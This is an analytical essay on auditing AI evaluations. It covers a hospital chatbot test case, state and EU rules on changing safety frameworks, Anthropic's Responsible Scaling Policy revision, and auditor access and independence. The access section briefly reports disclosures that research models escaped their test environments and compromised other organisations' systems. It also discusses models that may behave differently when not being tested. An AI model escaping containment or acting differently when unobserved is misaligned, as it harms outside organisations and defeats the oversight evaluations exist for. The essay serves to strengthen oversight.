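Suppose the hospital group launched its chatbot in January, and in March the vendor offers a new model. The group tests the new model on its 500 routine questions, having registered a pass mark of 95% beforehand. The model gets 460 right, or 92%, and fails. After reviewing its mistakes, the pharmacists propose dropping 40 questions that they think rely on leaflets the hospital replaced in February. The model got 20 of these wrong, so it would pass without them.

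The reason is a good one, so the group asks a pharmacist from another hospital, who has not seen any of the answers, to check all 500 questions against the list of replaced leaflets. The outside pharmacist finds 36 questions that rely on replaced leaflets. Only 24 of these are among the original 40. The new chatbot got the other 12 right, so nobody had checked them. The remaining 16 of the original 40 rely on leaflets that are still in use, and the new chatbot got eight of those wrong.

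The group also rescores the answers that the current chatbot gave in January.

| Questions counted | Current chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 480 (96.0%) | 460 (92.0%) |
| 460, without the pharmacists' 40 | 442 (96.1%) | 440 (95.7%) |
| 464, without the outside pharmacist's 36 | 447 (96.3%) | 436 (94.0%) |

The current chatbot's score hardly changes, so the shorter sets do not seem to be easier in general. The new chatbot gains 3.7 points with the pharmacists' list but only 2.0 with the outside pharmacist's, which leaves it just below the pass mark. With 464 questions, chance could easily account for a shortfall of one point. But the group agreed on the pass mark in advance, so it should either keep to that mark or test the chatbot on more questions under a rule that it writes down first.

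Dropping 36 questions also reduces what the evaluation covers. If they included the only questions about blood thinners, the evaluation would no longer test the chatbots on these drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding. The outside pharmacist therefore writes 36 replacements from the current leaflets, and the group tests both chatbots on them.

The board's January approval was sound at the time because the old leaflets were still in use. Since February, however, patients have been using the chatbot with new leaflets that nobody has tested it on. While evaluating a new model, the group has found a more urgent problem with the one it already uses.

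The group labels the revised test version 1.1 and records the date, the reason, both lists of questions and all six scores. The hospital's head of patient safety, who has no part in the chatbot project, signs the record. This might take the outside pharmacist two or three days. If the group had accepted the pharmacists' list, it would have launched a chatbot that failed 8 of 16 valid questions.

### What laws and codes require

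Developers of the most advanced models must now by law explain some changes to their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. These duties therefore cover the general rules for testing more than individual tests.

California's *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. After a "material modification", a developer has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change (DLA Piper, 2025). The law does not define that term, so developers have some freedom to decide which changes to explain.

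New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has almost the same rule. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires a framework to describe any criteria that trigger an update, which makes it a little harder for a developer to invent a trigger afterwards. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules and might clarify what counts as material.

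Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to add a changelog to every update of their framework, with a version number, a date and an account of how and why they changed it. They must reassess the framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, or sooner if they have grounds to think it is no longer adequate. They also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days.

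All three texts require a reason for the change, and either publication or a dated record. None requires the developer to apply the old and new rules to the same model, or to get an outsider's approval before making the change. Under the two state laws, a developer could release a model under its new rules and publish the justification up to 30 days after changing them. A poor justification could also satisfy the wording of these laws. New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The benefit of these laws is mostly that critics can read the developer's justification.

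Audits would add a check by someone other than the developer. Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits start a year later. Virginia has told state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would work.

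One of several proposals in Congress, a draft called the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license the auditors. In July, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as requiring audits and transparency reports. In September, OpenAI announced its support for parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

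### Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described how the company intended to assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. No other company had published such a policy before. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which changed what the company reports about its models and what it promises to do about the risks.

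Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has separate sections for Anthropic's recommendations to the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* describes the roadmap as a set of public, graded goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The policy also has rules for external review of the Risk Reports, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them.

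In exchange, Anthropic gave up many of its earlier commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of these was not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

In announcing the change, Anthropic said that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to AI Productivity, the company had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Anthropic also thought, in Mowshowitz's summary, that blindly following the old principle while rivals pressed ahead would not make the world safer.

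The last two reasons support different changes. An ambiguous threshold is ambiguous whatever a model scores, so ambiguity is a good reason to write a clearer threshold or to publish the evidence in more detail, as the Risk Reports do. It is not a reason to promise less if a model clearly turns out to be dangerous. Competition may be a reason for that, but it does not affect how well the tests work. It also fails the requirement that a reason hold whatever the result, because competitors only become a problem when a bad result would oblige the company to stop.

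Critics can add that such a commitment has value only if the company keeps it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Employees, customers and governments may have relied on it. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen much of the difficulty, even if the race has since become faster.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision, thinks the mistake was to make such specific commitments at all and prefers aspirational goals. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the revision, objects to treating every change as suspect, because this would make companies afraid to admit mistakes and slow to fix what isn't working. It argues that "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", and that readers should judge each change on its merits.

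Judging a change on its merits is sensible for a test, because outsiders can examine and run both the old and new versions. It works less well for a promise about what to do with the result. Outsiders usually know too little to judge such a change, and the company, which knows enough, has a stake in the answer. A presumption against loosening a limit gives outsiders some protection, although it will sometimes keep a bad limit in place for too long.

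In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the revised policy's roadmap and Risk Reports but observed that both still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not follow in practice.

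Anthropic has kept a good dated record of its policy changes. The changelog goes back to 2023, and Anthropic had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July, so readers can compare the wording of successive versions. The record would be even more informative if it stated, for each current model, what the old policy would have required and what the new one requires. Anthropic's August report came close to doing this for the changed threshold on novel weapons.

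The revision came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, so SB 53 would require the company to publish a justification only if this policy, rather than another document, were its framework under the law.

### Three kinds of audit

An auditor of an evaluation can do three rather different jobs.

| Audit | What the auditor checks | What the auditor needs | What the auditor may miss |
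|---|---|---|---|
| Process audit | Whether the evaluator followed the plan | The dated plan, full logs, interviews with staff | A plan that was bad from the start |
| Reproduction | Whether a second run gives about the same result | The same model version, questions, settings and scoring | A fault that recurs in every run |
| Design audit | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | All of the above, the reasons for the design, knowledge of the setting | Facts that nobody recorded or disclosed |

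The hospital group's first safety case would have passed a process audit, because the pharmacist read every urgent referral as planned. It would probably have passed a reproduction too, because another pharmacist reading the same referrals would have found no missed emergencies. Only a design audit would have shown that both pharmacists were reading the wrong conversations.

Process audits can take little work because the auditor can check a sample. If the pharmacists departed from their scoring criteria in 5% of 500 answers, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one departure. If they did so in only 1%, the chance falls to about 45–50%.

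A reproduction can overturn a conclusion even when the two scores are close. Suppose the hospital's chatbot referred all 300 urgent cases in the original test but missed two when an auditor reran them. The scores are 100% and 99.3%. But two misses in 300 are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2%, twice what the board will accept, so the group can no longer be confident that the chatbot is safe enough.

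Flexible evaluations need design audits most. Thousands of people may use a common benchmark, and any of them can find and publish a fault in its design. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist paper reported such faults. A tailored evaluation may be used only by the person who wrote it, in which case each change of method creates a design that nobody else has examined.

The Illinois law mainly requires a process audit. The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer complied with the law's section on frameworks, which includes following its own framework. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees regulators moving from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but a developer with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and get a clean report, unless the auditor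 chose to comment on the framework's quality.

### The records an auditor needs

The International Network's document is written for third-party evaluators who run automated tests, but much of its advice would also help whoever audits them. It tells evaluators to keep average scores and full logs, including the tested model's answers and the output of any model used for grading. They should also record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the test code and every relevant setting.

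To guard against selective reporting, evaluators should label each run as debugging, development or final, and record which settings they tried and discarded. An auditor can then see whether the published score came from a single final run or was the best of several. This check depends on complete logs, so it works better if someone other than the evaluators stores them.

The document also treats advance registration as best practice, in a stricter form than depositing a plan. Evaluators would document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing. A team that has already drafted its report, with a blank for the score, will find it harder to change the conclusion to suit the number. It may also notice before testing that no possible score would answer its question.

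However, the Network's document does not cover how to build new evaluations or interpret results, which are the two things a design audit is about. It also omits tests of AI agents, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps its users. An auditor could use it to check that a hospital kept proper records of an existing test, but it would be little help in judging whether the pharmacists' own questions support a decision to launch.

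This is the Network's first best-practice document, and its members are already filling some of the gaps. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes companion posts from three members. Singapore's post discusses how to test whole systems, including how to build realistic test environments and representative data. Canada's post argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, while withholding material that others could misuse, such as data on biological weapons. Its standard, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is that readers should have enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

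### Access is not enough

Each of the three kinds of audit requires more access than the one before. Documents and interviews are usually enough for a process audit, but the auditor has to run the model for a reproduction. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 proposal for third-party auditors, points out that it isn't easy to verify that the model a company submits is essentially the one it later releases.

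An auditor could test the released model on the same questions and compare the scores, but this detects only large differences. If both models score about 80% on 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about eight points, falling to about 2.5 points with 2,000 questions. Comparing the answers question by question would make the check more sensitive.

A design audit sometimes requires access to the model's internals. If a safety argument depends on the assumption that a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it, the model's answers alone may not be enough to verify that assumption. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to see the internal signals. A hospital can't give its auditor this access because the hospital doesn't have it either. The auditor can only list the assumption as unchecked or ask the vendor for evidence from someone who has examined the internals.

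Outsiders often have no access at all to the most capable models. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

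Leading companies have since promised to let outside evaluators see more of their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make this access produce useful results. The distinction in the title is sound, because access is only an opportunity to find something. Readers who learn that auditors spent a month inside a company still don't know what the auditors looked for. The Nimrod's independent adviser, for instance, never read the manufacturer's reports.

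Auditors can also find something important and be unable to show it to anyone. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before its final passage entitles auditors to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted ones, but lets developers make them work on the premises and restrict their notes and copies. The developer removes whatever it thinks it needs to before publishing the report. DLA Piper notes that the final law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version.

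Access becomes more useful if the auditor first writes down what question they will use it to answer and what finding would count against the developer. The hospital's auditor might state that more than one missed emergency in a random sample of conversations would undermine the claim. The auditor should also have the right to publish an overall verdict in their own words, even if the evidence stays confidential. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, so they need to know who the auditor is and who pays them.

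### Who pays the auditor and who controls the door

The Illinois General Assembly text forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. The audit report must name the people involved, describe any conflicts of interest and explain the methods.

These rules stop a developer from buying a particular verdict, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning auditors, or by requiring a developer to keep the same one for several years and explain any change. The mixed funding in the May proposal would also help.

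Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators are effectively the developers' subordinates, because they need access to the models and the developers can withdraw it. On this view, developers cooperate only until a result calls for something they don't want to do. This is probably too harsh as a description of every evaluator, since METR publicly rejected part of Anthropic's reasoning and still received extensive data for a later review. But Anthropic chose to give METR that access, and another company could have refused. A legal right to the necessary materials, like the one in Illinois, is a better basis for independence than a developer's goodwill.

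*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust if the evaluators have no privacy from the developer, though most discussion of access is about protecting developers' secrets. An auditor who sends secret questions through a company's ordinary interface may reveal them to the company, which could then train on them or recognise the auditor next time. The hospital's auditor faces the same risk with the vendor, and could reduce it by sending the test cases from ordinary patient accounts or using each set only once.

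### Who is able to judge a design

The strongest practical objection to design audits is that few people can do them well. To review the hospital's evaluation, an auditor has to know which symptoms are urgent, how patients describe them, how many test cases are needed to support a claim, and how language models fail. The Illinois text specifies auditors with experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of advanced models. Such experts are scarce, and developers can usually pay them more than auditors can. Leveson made a similar objection to safety cases.

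One reply is that no single person needs to know everything. A pharmacist, a statistician and someone who tests language models could each review part of the hospital's design in a day or two. The pharmacist can notice that the referral check leaves out missed emergencies without knowing how the model works. Someone still has to combine the three reviews, since specialists working separately may miss a fault that involves more than one field.

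If a second hospital adopts the first one's design, its reviewers can concentrate on the changes instead of starting from scratch. Version numbers and dated records make this much easier, because a reviewer of version 1.1 can see at once that the pharmacists replaced 36 questions and why.

The International Network describes using language models to search transcripts for cheating or remarks about being tested, as long as evaluators check a representative sample of the findings against human judgements. This saves experts some of the reading and gives them more time for the design, though they still need to know as much.

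Not every evaluation needs a design audit. In a companion post that UK AISI describes, France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step. They can then start with light tests and go deeper only if these suggest a problem. The same approach would suit audits. A chatbot that gives visitors a hospital's opening hours would need a process audit at most, while one that advises patients about symptoms needs a design audit before launch and after every important change.

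These replies are fairly convincing for hospitals, because many pharmacists and statisticians have most of the necessary knowledge. They are weaker for claims about catastrophic risk from the newest models, because much of the relevant expertise and information is inside the companies. METR's criticism of the survey in Anthropic's February report shows that outsiders can find weaknesses, but few organisations have METR's experience or access. An evaluator who can't find a competent reviewer for a new design may do better with a design that others have already examined, even if it fits the deployment slightly less well.
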